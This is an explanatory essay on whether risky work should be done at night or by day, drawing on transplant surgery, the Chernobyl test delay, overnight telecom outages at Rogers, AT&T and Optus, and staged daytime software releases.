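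Comparisons of night and day transplants using organs stored on ordinary ice mostly show that the hour has little effect. A study by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Langmuur and colleagues, comes closest to testing the decision to delay surgery. Surgeons kept lungs on ordinary ice until morning instead of transplanting them at night, and graft dysfunction and survival were similar. Either the extra hours on ice and the hour of surgery both mattered little, or the harm from longer storage cancelled the benefit of operating by day.

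A cleaner trial would store every organ the same way, randomly assign half the patients to surgery that night and half to surgery in the morning, and record how long each team had slept. The morning organs would still be older, but the Groningen trial suggests that this matters little for livers kept on a pump. The trial would have to be very large. Suppose that operating at night raised deaths within a year from 5% to 6%. Moving 36% of transplants into the day, as Groningen did, would then prevent about one death in 280 transplants, and Groningen takes more than three years to do that many. The lack of a visible improvement in survival therefore doesn't show whether tired surgeons do some harm.

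The gains in staffing and in surgeons' lives are easier to establish. A transplant team that starts at 8 a.m. has usually slept at home, and a hospital can arrange for its most experienced people to be there. Surgeons in Groningen could also transplant a heart or lung one day and the same patient's liver the next morning. When one patient turned out to have cancer too advanced for a transplant, the surgeons kept the liver on the pump while they prepared someone else. The review *Machine perfusion for liver transplantation* reports that livers are more likely to go unused at night, even after adjustment for their quality. If longer storage lets hospitals use some of those livers, it could easily save more lives than any improvement in the surgeons' alertness.

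### Making the wait cheaper

Transplant researchers have reduced the harm caused by delay, which doctors treating appendicitis and hip fracture can measure but do little to change. Suppose that, with the organ on ice, waiting until morning causes three extra deaths per hundred patients, while operating at night causes one, including any due to fatigue. Surgeons should then operate at night. If better storage reduces the deaths from waiting to almost none, preventing that one death is enough reason to wait, and so is having a better-staffed hospital during the day. Better storage can therefore justify daytime surgery without any new evidence about fatigue.

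Money then becomes a larger part of the decision. Some hospitals keep livers at body temperature on a more elaborate machine, which has let them move as many as 89% of transplants into the day. Bodewes and colleagues cite an estimate that this adds more than $47,000 to the cost of the hospital stay. If daytime surgery saved one life per hundred transplants and the machine had no other benefit, each life saved would cost about $4.7 million. The machine does have other benefits, including letting hospitals test whether a doubtful liver works. The Groningen group says cold pumping is cheaper but gives no figure. An incubator for lungs is simpler still.

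Daytime transplants also take theatre time from planned patients, which is one reason Langmuur and colleagues would leave the choice to each hospital. Donor teams still remove organs at night, and in the first Groningen trial a specialist watched the pump throughout. Staff there now prefer to start warming and testing riskier livers between 3 and 4 a.m., so that surgeons can decide early in the morning whether to use them.

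## The Chernobyl test that slipped into the night shift

Transplant surgeons delay operations so that a rested team can carry them out by day. At the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, a delay moved a turbine test from day to night. Engineers planned to run the test at Unit 4 on the afternoon of 25 April 1986, but the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to wait. The night shift began the test at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April, and the reactor exploded within about a minute.

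The test was meant to show whether a turbine could power the reactor's cooling-water pumps during a power cut. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the designers meant it to run the pumps if the station lost outside electricity just as a large coolant pipe broke, as Chornobyl NPP's *Background, chronology of the accident* explains. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without this test. At Unit 3, engineers had found in 1982 that the turbine could not supply enough current for long enough, and they ran further tests in 1984 and 1985. A maintenance shutdown of Unit 4 gave them another chance to run the test.

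### From 2 p.m. to 1.23 a.m.

The times in the table come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same volume contains two Soviet reports, one by a state commission and one by a working group of experts. Power is in megawatts (MW) of heat, and full power was 3,200 MW. The rod margin measures how much neutron-absorbing capacity the control rods still had in the core, counted in standard rods. The rules required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell below 15 rods.

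| Time | Shift | Power | Rod margin | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 1.06 a.m. | Night | 3,200 MW | 31 | Operators start to reduce power |
| 3.47 a.m. | Night | 1,600 MW | | |
| 7.10 a.m. | Night | 1,500 MW | 13.2 | |
| 2 p.m. | Day | about 1,500 MW | | Staff disconnect the emergency cooling; grid controller asks for a delay |
| 3.20 p.m. | Day | about 1,500 MW | 16.8 | |
| 11.10 p.m. | Evening | about 1,500 MW | 26 | Operators resume the reduction |
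| 26 April, 12.05 a.m. | Night | 720 MW | | |
| 12.28 a.m. | Night | 500 MW, then 30 MW | | Power collapses |
| 1.03 a.m. | Night | 200 MW | | Power stabilises |
| 1.22 a.m. | Night | 200 MW | 6 to 8 | Experts calculated this margin after the accident |
| 1.23 a.m. | Night | 200 MW | | Test starts; an operator presses the emergency stop 36 seconds later |

The figure of 13.2 is probably too low, because the computer had left out twelve automatic rods. A detailed timeline hosted by HWiNFO puts the true figure at about 18. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, staff disconnected the emergency cooling about an hour after the grid controller intervened, but the IAEA lists both events at 2 p.m.

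The IAEA reports that the test programme called for 700 MW, while Nuclear Engineering International gives the planned level as about 30% of full power. Both figures are more than three times the power at which the test took place.

### What the delay did to the reactor

Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, neutrons destroy less xenon while the existing iodine keeps decaying, so xenon builds up for several hours before declining. To hold the power steady during this buildup, operators have to withdraw control rods, which lowers the rod margin.

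The recorded margins suggest that the postponement helped, although popular accounts often blame it for a build-up of xenon. The margin fell after the first power cut and had recovered to 26 rods by 11.10 p.m. If the test had gone ahead in the afternoon, the day shift would have had to reduce power further with a margin of only about 17 rods. The Soviet working group calculated that the margin had almost returned to its starting value by 10 p.m. The IAEA's advisers list the hours at half power among the reasons the operators later couldn't reach the planned test power, but the working group's calculation fits the measurements better.

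During the second reduction, operators lowered the power past 700 MW to about 500 MW, and it collapsed while they were switching from one automatic control system to another. The IAEA's advisers called this an operator error in 1986, but by 1992 they thought there might have been no error as such. The Soviet commission could not establish why the power collapsed. Razim Davletbaev, who was in the control room, recalled that the collapse delayed the test again, according to *Part 4* of a history on the blog Chernobyl Critical.

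Xenon was now building up again, and the operators withdrew more rods to raise the power. They got it to 200 MW and decided to run the test at that level. They probably didn't know the rod margin, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

### What the delay did to the crew

Because of the postponement, the test passed through three crews, and each seems to have known the programme less well than the one before. Igor Kazachkov, who led the day shift, later said that his crew had prepared all morning and was 15 minutes from starting when the call to postpone came. Yuri Tregub took over at 4 p.m. and spent several hours reading the programme, which he found vague. He telephoned Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who was to oversee the test, and said he had a lot of questions. Dyatlov told Tregub not to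 start without him.

Alexander Akimov took over at midnight, 28 minutes before the power collapsed, so he had little time to read the programme. When he sat down to read it, Dyatlov scolded him for taking too long and hurried him out of his chair, according to *Part 2* of the blog's history, which also criticises the decision to keep reducing power during the shift change.

These are mostly recollections from people whose conduct was under scrutiny after the disaster. Akimov was also familiar with the job, having led the night shift 24 hours earlier, when operators began to reduce the power. Tregub was still in the control room after midnight. In an account published by Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov described the reactor at midnight as normal, at 760 MW with a margin of 24 rods.

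The operators were also under pressure to finish. The unit was about to shut down for maintenance, so if they abandoned the test, they would probably have to wait a long time for another chance. The Soviet commission wrote that staff at nuclear stations had a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what, and that this played a role on the night of the accident.

Sleepiness is harder to establish. The IAEA's analysis of the causes mentions neither tiredness nor the change of crew. The power collapsed at 12.28 a.m. and the test started at 1.23 a.m., both before the circadian low, which begins at about 2 a.m. Some of the operators may have been tired anyway if they had been up since the morning, but tiredness isn't needed to explain their decisions, because nobody had told them how dangerous the reactor was in this state.

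### The reactor and the emergency stop

Two features of the design made it so dangerous to run the reactor at low power with few rods in the core. The first was that steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more water boiled, the chain reaction could speed up and boil still more. This feedback grew stronger as operators withdrew rods.

The second was the shape of the control rods. Each of the main rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part could reach it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, the emergency stop could cause a surge in power.

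Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina station in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other stations about it and said he would change the design, but didn't. At Chernobyl, instruments registered a rapid rise in power three seconds after the operator pressed the emergency stop. The Soviet commission concluded that pressing it set off the accident, though it couldn't establish why the operator had done so. The IAEA's advisers thought that inserting the rods was probably decisive but did not claim to know what had started the surge.

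In 1986 the same advisers had largely accepted the Soviet government's account, which blamed the operators. Their 1992 report puts much more weight on the reactor's design and on a poor safety culture, in which everyone from designers to regulators gave safety too little attention. It still calls the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", above all their on-the-spot changes to the test. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* likewise blames a flawed design and inadequately trained staff. Dyatlov, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison, disputed parts of the 1992 report in *Nuclear Engineering International*, including the claim that high coolant flow had made water boil at the bottom of the core.

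The commission described a scenario in which nobody breaks a rule, and it is the best evidence that the schedule was not the main cause. A reactor is running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when a fault makes the control system cut its power to between 200 and 300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut the reactor down could then lead to a similar accident. This could have happened at any time of day and with any crew.

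### Whether the day shift would have stopped

The day shift knew the programme, so it would not have had to learn the test while the power was falling, and it had two hours left before the next change of shift. It might well have held the reactor at 700 MW. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at that power, though it noted that nobody had yet studied the question.

But the day shift had already kept the reactor running when it had a reason to stop. The rod margin read below 15 from about 7 a.m. until 1.30 p.m. Kazachkov later said that none of them connected the margin with a nuclear accident, and that he believed he would have lost his job for shutting down. He also disconnected the emergency cooling, although Tregub recalled that he had objected to it. The same crew would probably not have abandoned the test in the afternoon even if the power had been too low.

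The operators also had to stop the test early. The commission believed that using the emergency stop at any time from about 12.30 a.m. would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, even a careful, fully rested operator who abandoned the test at 12.45 a.m. and pressed the button could have caused an accident. The day shift was probably less likely to bring the reactor to 200 MW with so few rods in the core, but if it had, it would have been in as much danger as the night shift.

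### A postponement with no new plan

At 2 p.m. nobody set a new time for the test. It was to start whenever the grid controller released the unit. The controller did so at 11.10 p.m., when the evening shift had 50 minutes left. Reducing the power to 720 MW then took 55 minutes. Anyone who had worked this out at 11.10 p.m. would have seen that the night shift, which hadn't yet arrived, would have to run the test.

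The station's managers had at least two other options. If the grid could take the electricity, they could have kept the reactor at half power until the day shift arrived at 8 a.m., which would have delayed the maintenance by about nine hours. They could also have shut the reactor down without the test. Either would have been a minor setback compared with a serious accident, but the managers did not think they were risking one.

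The chief engineer had authorised staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system for the test, but because the test was postponed, the system stayed disconnected for more than 11 hours. The IAEA's advisers wrote that this would have complied with the rules only if the planned test had included the long wait, which it did not. Tregub left the system off because reconnecting it was heavy manual work and his crew might soon have had to disconnect it again. According to HWiNFO, a single valve took about 45 minutes to close. The advisers don't think the disconnection affected the accident, but if a large pipe had burst that evening, the reactor would have had no emergency cooling.

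An approval should therefore expire. If the chief engineer's approval had expired when the day shift ended at 4 p.m., the evening shift would have had to reconnect the cooling, and the test could not have gone ahead that night without a new approval. Whoever gives a new approval should first set a start time, make sure the crew has read the programme and has enough of its shift left, and check that the system is still in the state the plan assumes. If any of these requirements isn't met, the operation should be cancelled. The same applies to an AI agent's request that has waited overnight, because the system it would change may no longer be the same.

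The test again needed fresh approval when the power collapsed. The IAEA's advisers wrote that when a test can't go as planned, staff should stop and follow a prepared process for evaluating any change. The operators instead changed the power level themselves and carried on.

Asking the managers again would have helped only if they understood the danger, and they probably didn't. The commission found that even the people who wrote the test programme did not know how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions. A rule that cancelled the test if the power fell below 700 MW could have worked without anyone knowing why lower power was dangerous, but only if there was a safe way to stop, and by 12.30 a.m. the emergency stop may no longer have been safe. The safest time to ask whether the test should still go ahead was 11.10 p.m., before the operators reduced the power further.

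## Network changes made at night: Rogers, AT&T and Optus

Telephone companies deliberately change live networks at night, unlike the Chernobyl test, which ended up on the night shift by accident. They work during a maintenance window, usually in the few hours after midnight, because few customers are awake to notice a failure. According to *Response to RFIs* (2022), a letter from the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers to its regulator, these windows "always" fall in the very early morning, when traffic is lowest. Low traffic also leaves spare capacity, so engineers can take one device out of service and let others carry its load.

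The reasoning for making network changes at night depends on engineers noticing and repairing faults before customers wake up. Engineers did not do so in three large outages, at Rogers, AT&T and the Australian company Optus.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers ran its mobile, home internet and business services through one core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. It had started in February and completed five phases without incident. The sixth began at 2.27 a.m. on Friday 8 July.

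Routers exchange lists of the destinations they can reach, and each entry is called a route. Rogers' distribution routers, which sit between customers and the core, held routes to the whole internet. A filter limited how many of these routes reached the core routers, which could not handle them all. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the regulator, staff deleted this filter at 4.43 a.m. while tidying up the configuration. The distribution routers then flooded the core with routes.

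The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4.58 a.m. the flood of routes had overwhelmed every core router. This probably explains why Rogers dates the failure to 4.45 and Xona dates the outage from 4.58. A cap on the number of routes each core router would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

Rogers had rated the first change in the series as high-risk and later ones as medium. Its algorithm lowered the rating when earlier changes had succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was low. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. Xona considered this contrary to industry practice, since a change to this kind of filter should always count as high-risk.

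Five successful phases were weak evidence that the next would be safe. If every phase had the same chance of failing, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% per phase. The phases also involved different changes, so success in one was a poor guide to the next.

Finding the fault took about 14 hours, until roughly 6.45 p.m. Engineers normally managed the network remotely through the core that had failed, so they lost access to the equipment they needed to inspect. Most also had Rogers phones, which had stopped working. The incident manager started a conference call after 47 minutes, and staff reached the network operations centre after 2 hours and 7 minutes. Rogers didn't send other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites until nearly five hours into the outage.

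Rogers had made several changes during that night's maintenance window, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Its incident team suspected two of them. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers. Companies have an incentive to fit several changes into one window because quiet hours are scarce, but each change adds a possible cause to rule out if something breaks.

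More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted through the working day. It disrupted Interac, which handles electronic payments across Canada, and prevented many people from calling 911. Rogers also failed to deliver four emergency alerts to phones in Saskatchewan. Most customers had service again after nearly 24 hours.

### AT&T, 22 February 2024

At AT&T, one employee misconfigured a new piece of network equipment and another added it to the live network at 2.42 a.m. Central time, during a routine overnight maintenance window. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

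Three minutes later, the network disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading. The outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911.

Engineers took nearly two hours to remove the faulty equipment. If service had returned then, the outage would have ended by about 5 a.m., and the night window would have worked fairly well. But every phone tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register devices on the network. Registrations did not return to normal until 12.30 p.m., and some calls kept failing after that. AT&T announced at 2.10 p.m. that it had restored service to everyone, but the FCC says full recovery took more than 12 hours, which means it came after 2.45 p.m.

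Low traffic does little to reduce the surge of phones registering with the network. A phone that is making no calls at 4 a.m. still has to register, so the size of the surge depends on how many phones are switched on. AT&T would have faced much the same surge at any hour.

A national network also has no single quiet hour, because it spans several time zones. When the AT&T employee added the equipment, it was 3.42 a.m. in New York and 12.42 a.m. in Los Angeles. When Rogers staff deleted the filter, it was 1.43 a.m. in Vancouver, but people in Toronto would start work within a few hours.

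### Optus, 18 September 2025

The Optus outage affected far fewer calls, but they were emergency calls. Engineers at Nokia, an Optus contractor, were upgrading the software on 18 firewalls, which control traffic between parts of a network. They had upgraded 15 without trouble, but when they worked on the sixteenth, callers in several parts of Australia could no longer reach Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. RNZ (2025) reports that the work took place after midnight.

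Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, and published it in December 2025. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a critical blog post that quotes the review at length, lists the ten mistakes Schott identified.

Engineers had not isolated the device from the network in six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall, but this time a network engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate it as a precaution. But the method Nokia had chosen, which dated from 2022, did not automatically divert traffic before engineers locked the gateway. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the method and did not notice the missing step. Ordinary calls switched to another route automatically, but emergency calls did not. Staff had also classified the change as having no impact and the firewall as low-risk.

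An earlier safety measure may have contributed. Optus had reduced the time its network spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because one model of phone had trouble reconnecting after a failed call. Schott thought this was the only significant difference in how Optus and other Australian networks handled Triple Zero calls. Optus has since changed it back to 600 seconds.

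Optus and Nokia each received an alert during the upgrade that gave them an early chance to catch the fault. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the work. Optus engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia's command centre whether the upgrade had triggered their alert, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the upgrade afterwards also did not notice that more calls were failing.

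Emergency calls kept failing for almost 14 hours, until the afternoon. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call Triple Zero. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about 75% of the calls failed, which would be roughly 450 calls.

Early press accounts linked the outage to four deaths, as Information Age notes, but reports published with the review, including Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025), give two. The later figure is probably more accurate, although a failed call before a death doesn't prove that an ambulance would have saved the person.

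### Outages that last into the day

All three outages began while most customers were asleep and continued after they woke up. The advantage of a night start disappears quickly as an outage continues. The table shows how many waking hours an outage would cover, assuming customers are awake from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m.

| Start of outage | Lasts 2 hours | Lasts 6 hours | Lasts 12 hours | Lasts 24 hours |
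|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 2.45 a.m. (as at AT&T) | 0 | 1.75 | 7.75 | 16 |
| 4.45 a.m. (as at Rogers) | 0 | 3.75 | 9.75 | 16 |
| 10 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 p.m. | 2 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

A short outage clearly does less harm at night. A 12-hour outage does slightly more harm if it starts at 4.45 a.m. than if it starts at 2 p.m., because the afternoon outage continues into the night. A 24-hour outage covers every hour of the day whenever it begins. Rogers' outage was close to that length for most customers, so making the change at night hardly reduced the harm.

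The time within the window also matters. Engineers have seven hours to repair a midnight fault before people wake up, but only a little over two if the fault happens at 4.45 a.m. Rogers began work at 2.27 a.m. and deleted the filter more than two hours later. A company could set a latest time for each risky step, based on how long it would take to undo the change and reconnect customers. If undoing a change takes two hours and reconnecting every phone takes ten, as at AT&T, even midnight is too late to finish by morning. Reconnecting phones faster would then help more than choosing a different hour.

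The table treats an hour without service at night as harmless, which is a reasonable approximation for video streaming or card payments but much less so for emergency calls. Fewer people call an ambulance at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., but a failed call is just as dangerous for the person making it.

### Slow detection

Rogers and AT&T had total failures, which people were bound to notice quickly. The Optus fault blocked one kind of call in some regions while nearly everything else worked, and such a fault is harder to find when traffic is low.

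Suppose a region normally has 20 emergency calls an hour by day and 5 an hour at night, and a fault blocks three-quarters of them. By day, 5 calls an hour would still get through. A number that low would occur by chance only about once in 14,000 hours, so an automatic alarm could safely treat it as a fault. At night, only about one call an hour would get through. One or none would occur by chance about once in every 25 night-time hours, so an alarm set to catch the fault within an hour would also go off falsely about once every three nights, counting eight hours to a night. A company with ten such regions would get about three false alarms a night, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

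Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which made the failure harder to detect. If the affected region made 5% of the country's calls, losing three-quarters of them would lower the total by less than 4%, a drop that is easy to mistake for normal variation. The Australian regulator said it would consider whether Optus had adequate systems to warn it of faults, according to a government briefing in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187 documents released*.

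Companies also find faults through customer complaints, which arrive more slowly at night too. If a company reacts only after 50 failed calls, for example, 50 calls will fail whether the fault begins at 1 a.m. or 1 p.m., though reaching 50 takes longer at night because traffic is lower. A night window therefore doesn't reduce the harm from a fault that the company discovers through its customers.

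Testing straight after the change avoids this problem. Optus engineers could have arranged with the operators to make a few emergency calls through each affected part of the network, and found the fault without waiting for real callers. The FCC concluded that a better test after installation might also have helped AT&T find its misconfigured equipment sooner. But AT&T's network shut down within three minutes, so faster diagnosis would have shortened the outage rather than prevented it.

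Other organisations may be slow to learn of a fault even when the company knows about it. Rogers told the operators of the 911 networks at 8.39 a.m., almost four hours after the failure. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's emergency alerts, learned of the outage from news reports and its own staff's connection problems, and contacted Rogers at 9.25 a.m. Rogers said it could not warn anyone earlier because its operations centre had no connection.

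### Tiredness and staffing

In their published reports, investigators do not blame tiredness or thin staffing at night for any of the outages. The FCC lists eight causes and contributing factors for AT&T's outage, mainly missing reviews, inadequate tests and weak technical safeguards. None of the ten mistakes Schott lists concerns how long people had been awake or how many were on duty. Xona's published report, which has many redactions, doesn't mention fatigue either.

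After AT&T's outage, the FCC reminded companies of six practices in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), including testing changes in a laboratory and preparing a plan to reverse them. None of the six concerns the time of day or rest. In a July 2026 filing listed on the CRTC's page about the case, *General Information*, Rogers says it has carried out all of Xona's recommendations. The published recommendations don't include moving changes to the daytime.

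This is only weak evidence that nobody was tired, because investigators may not have asked. The regulator asked Rogers 22 questions about the outage itself, on topics from the root cause to social media messages, but none about how long the staff making the change had worked or slept. Surfing Complexity criticises the Schott review for listing what engineers failed to notice without asking why they missed it, an approach that could easily overlook tiredness.

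Most of the decisive errors came before the night's work began. Rogers had already decided to delete the filter and rated the change as low-risk. Someone at AT&T had misconfigured the equipment and nobody had reviewed the work, and Nokia had chosen and approved a method without the step that diverted traffic. The published accounts don't give the times of these decisions, but planning and review can happen during the day. Well-rested engineers carrying out the same plans at 10 a.m. would probably have caused the same failures.

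Tiredness more plausibly affected what people did during the night. At AT&T, the second employee loaded a change without confirming that anyone had approved it, a kind of lapse that is more likely during the circadian low. But AT&T's system should have blocked the change at any hour, and the company now requires confirmation of the review before maintenance can begin. The engineers who dismissed the alerts during the Optus upgrade may also have been tired, but maintenance often sets off alerts, so well-rested engineers might have dismissed them too.

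Thin staffing can explain only a small part of the delay at Rogers. If the failure had occurred at 2 p.m., more engineers would have been at work, which might have saved the two hours it took staff to reach the operations centre. But they would still have lost remote access, and most of their phones would not have worked. Staff also searched all day Friday before finding the cause that evening. At Optus, too, emergency calls were still failing hours into the working day, so having more people at work was evidently not enough to reveal the fault.

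Scheduling the changes at night may also have led staff to review them less carefully than daytime changes, if the companies assumed that a failure at night would do little harm. The published findings don't show that this happened at Rogers, AT&T or Optus. But staff at Rogers and Optus had rated their changes as low-risk or as having no impact, and in both cases the impact was severe.

### The missing denominator

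All three changes happened at night, but this doesn't show that night is a dangerous time to make changes. That would require comparing the share of changes that fail at night with the share that fail during the day. News reports and official inquiries cover the failures but don't give the total number of changes made in either period.

If a company makes 9,000 changes a year at night and 1,000 by day, and one in a thousand fails whatever the hour, it will have about nine failures at night and one by day. Someone who looked only at the failures might conclude that night changes are nine times as dangerous, although the risk per change is the same.

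The same figures show how little we can learn from three outages. The table's second column gives the share of failures that would happen at night if 90% of changes were made at night. The third gives the chance that three failures picked at random all happened at night.

| True risk of a night change | Share of failures at night | Chance that all three are at night |
|---|---|---|
| Half the daytime risk | 82% | 55% |
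| Same as the daytime risk | 90% | 73% |
| Twice the daytime risk | 95% | 85% |

Three night-time failures would be unsurprising under every possibility in the table. They favour the last possibility over the first by only about 1.6 to 1, which would hardly sway anyone who already had reason to believe either. If Rogers does all of its maintenance at night, its own record can't help, because it has no daytime changes for comparison.

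The three outages are a biased sample. A night-time fault that engineers repair by 5 a.m. rarely makes the news, whereas the same fault at noon might. The night changes that become well known are therefore mostly those whose effects lasted into the day, and they make night maintenance look worse than it usually is. Even in these projects, most of the work succeeded, including five phases at Rogers and 15 firewalls at Optus.

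Official statistics would not easily fill the gap. American mobile companies must report an outage to the FCC if it lasts at least 30 minutes and is large enough, for example if it could affect 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service. The FCC treats these reports as confidential. Even if they were public, they would show only how many outages occurred at each hour, not how many changes caused no trouble.

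The companies could learn more from their own records. Rogers issues a ticket for each network change, and it had marked an earlier change that night as completed with no issues. If the tickets also record the time, as they presumably do, Rogers could calculate how often changes fail at each hour. It would have to compare similar changes, because companies probably schedule the riskiest ones for the quietest hours, just as hospitals operate at night mainly on patients who cannot wait.

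A company that makes network changes only at night could still compare changes made soon after midnight with similar changes made between 3 and 5 a.m. If tiredness matters, the later changes should fail more often, especially when the engineers have been awake since the previous morning. Recording how long each engineer had been awake would make this a much better test of fatigue. To find out whether daytime changes are safer overall, the company would have to make some changes during working hours, as some software companies already do.

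## Software changes made in working hours

Unlike Rogers and AT&T, some organisations change their systems while their engineers are at work. A failure at 10 a.m. affects more users than one at 3 a.m., but the people who can repair it are already at their desks.

DESY, a German research centre that runs particle accelerators, does some of its computer maintenance during normal working hours. DESY's *Maintenance Policy* gives mainly staffing reasons for this. More specialists are available during the day, both at DESY and at the manufacturer, and the person on night standby doesn't have to deal with a fault. Some users work around the clock, so night maintenance would still disrupt them, at a time when nobody is there to answer questions. DESY still does major work, such as maintenance on its data centre's network, outside core hours.

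For a similar reason, Amazon avoids starting automatic releases at night, at weekends and on holidays, when on-call engineers take longer to respond. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, described the company's release process in a 2020 article, which Amazon's cloud computing business reprinted in comments to a US standards agency (AWS, 2021).

Neither organisation's reasons depend on how alert its engineers are. In *Why we don't schedule deployments during off-hours*, however, a developer at the software company Scout prefers weekday mornings, partly because they are at their best at 10 a.m. and partly because the team will be around all day if something goes wrong.

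### How a staged release works

Releasing a change to every customer at once in the middle of the day would be risky, so companies that release by day usually start with a small share of machines or users. Engineers call this stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited release of a change, followed by an evaluation.

At Amazon, a colleague first reviews the code, and normally nobody has to approve it after that. Software then tests the code on copies of the system that customers don't use. If it passes, Amazon releases it in the stages below. A Region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, divided into several separate zones. Amazon had 24 Regions and 76 zones at the time.

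| Stage | Where the new code runs | Typical minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | At most 10% of requests in a Region or zone | 1 hour |
| First wave | A quiet Region, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | A busy Region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Several Regions at once | 2 to 4 hours each |

Every wave begins by deploying the new code to one machine. The system then usually replaces the code on no more than a third of a Region's machines at a time, so the rest can handle the load.

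Software monitors error rates, delays and processor use throughout. If any of them crosses a set limit, the system automatically starts a rollback to the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts work on the problem. The single machine needs its own alarm, because a fault there hardly changes the overall figures. If the machine handles 10% of requests and fails on 5% of those, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point.

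Automatic monitoring also makes it less important whether the person watching a release is tired, because a program works as well at 4 a.m. as it does during the day. Slack, which makes a workplace messaging service, ran a monitoring bot alongside its staff for three months. The bot caught problems faster and more consistently than people did, according to Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys*, though Slack was judging its own tool. Slack then let the bot handle releases by itself.

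The waits between stages have to include enough traffic as well as enough time. An Amazon team can require, for example, at least 100 requests of a certain kind before a release continues. If a fault affects one request in a hundred, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all 100 requests succeed and the fault goes unnoticed. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. Collecting 300 requests takes longer at night, and daytime traffic is also more likely to expose faults that appear only under heavy load.

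Even companies that promote staged releases don't use them for every release. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that the delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary.

### Release calendars

Amazon's release system has a calendar of times when a release may start. The calendar excludes nights, weekends and office holidays. Many teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, because some faults take hours to appear. If a change is ready at 7 p.m. on Thursday and the team doesn't release on Fridays, the system holds it until Monday.

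The calendar controls when a release starts, but the new code keeps running after hours. Suppose a team allows releases from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. The code reaches one machine at 10 a.m. on Monday and the whole of the first Region by 1 p.m. The 12-hour wait ends at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, but the second wave can't start until 9 a.m. The first Region runs the new code all night, and automatic rollback is its main protection. At this pace, a typical change takes four or five working days to reach every Region.

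The system also blocks new releases while a serious alarm is active, because another change could make the problem worse. Engineers can override the block if they need the change to repair the fault. For an urgent security fix, they can shorten the waits, but some of the company's most senior engineers must review the change and people must watch the release. Without such exceptions, a release calendar could delay the repair of a known fault until morning.

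### Comparing the harm by night and by day

One way to compare night and day releases is to count user-hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the time the failure lasts. Suppose a failure at 3 a.m. affects 10,000 users an hour until 7 a.m. and 100,000 an hour after that. A failure at 10 a.m. affects 100,000 users an hour, and engineers fix it in one hour, so the harm is 100,000 user-hours. If the night repair takes T hours and continues past 7 a.m.,

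harm at night = 4 × 10,000 + (T − 4) × 100,000

This reaches 100,000 when T is 4.6, so if failures are equally likely at both hours, releasing at night is better only if the repair takes less than 4 hours 36 minutes. The table also includes releases that reach only 10% of users.

| Release | Repair time | Harm in user-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Night, all users | 1 hour | 10,000 |
| Night, all users | 4 hours | 40,000 |
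| Night, all users | 6 hours | 240,000 |
| Day, all users | 1 hour | 100,000 |
| Night, 10% of users | 6 hours | 24,000 |
| Day, 10% of users | 1 hour | 10,000 |

Limiting a release to 10% of users reduces the harm by the same factor during the day and at night, so the break-even repair time is still 4.6 hours. A daytime release limited in this way causes 10,000 user-hours of harm, the same as a full night release that engineers repair in an hour. Staging releases therefore makes the choice of hour less important, but it doesn't make day better than night.

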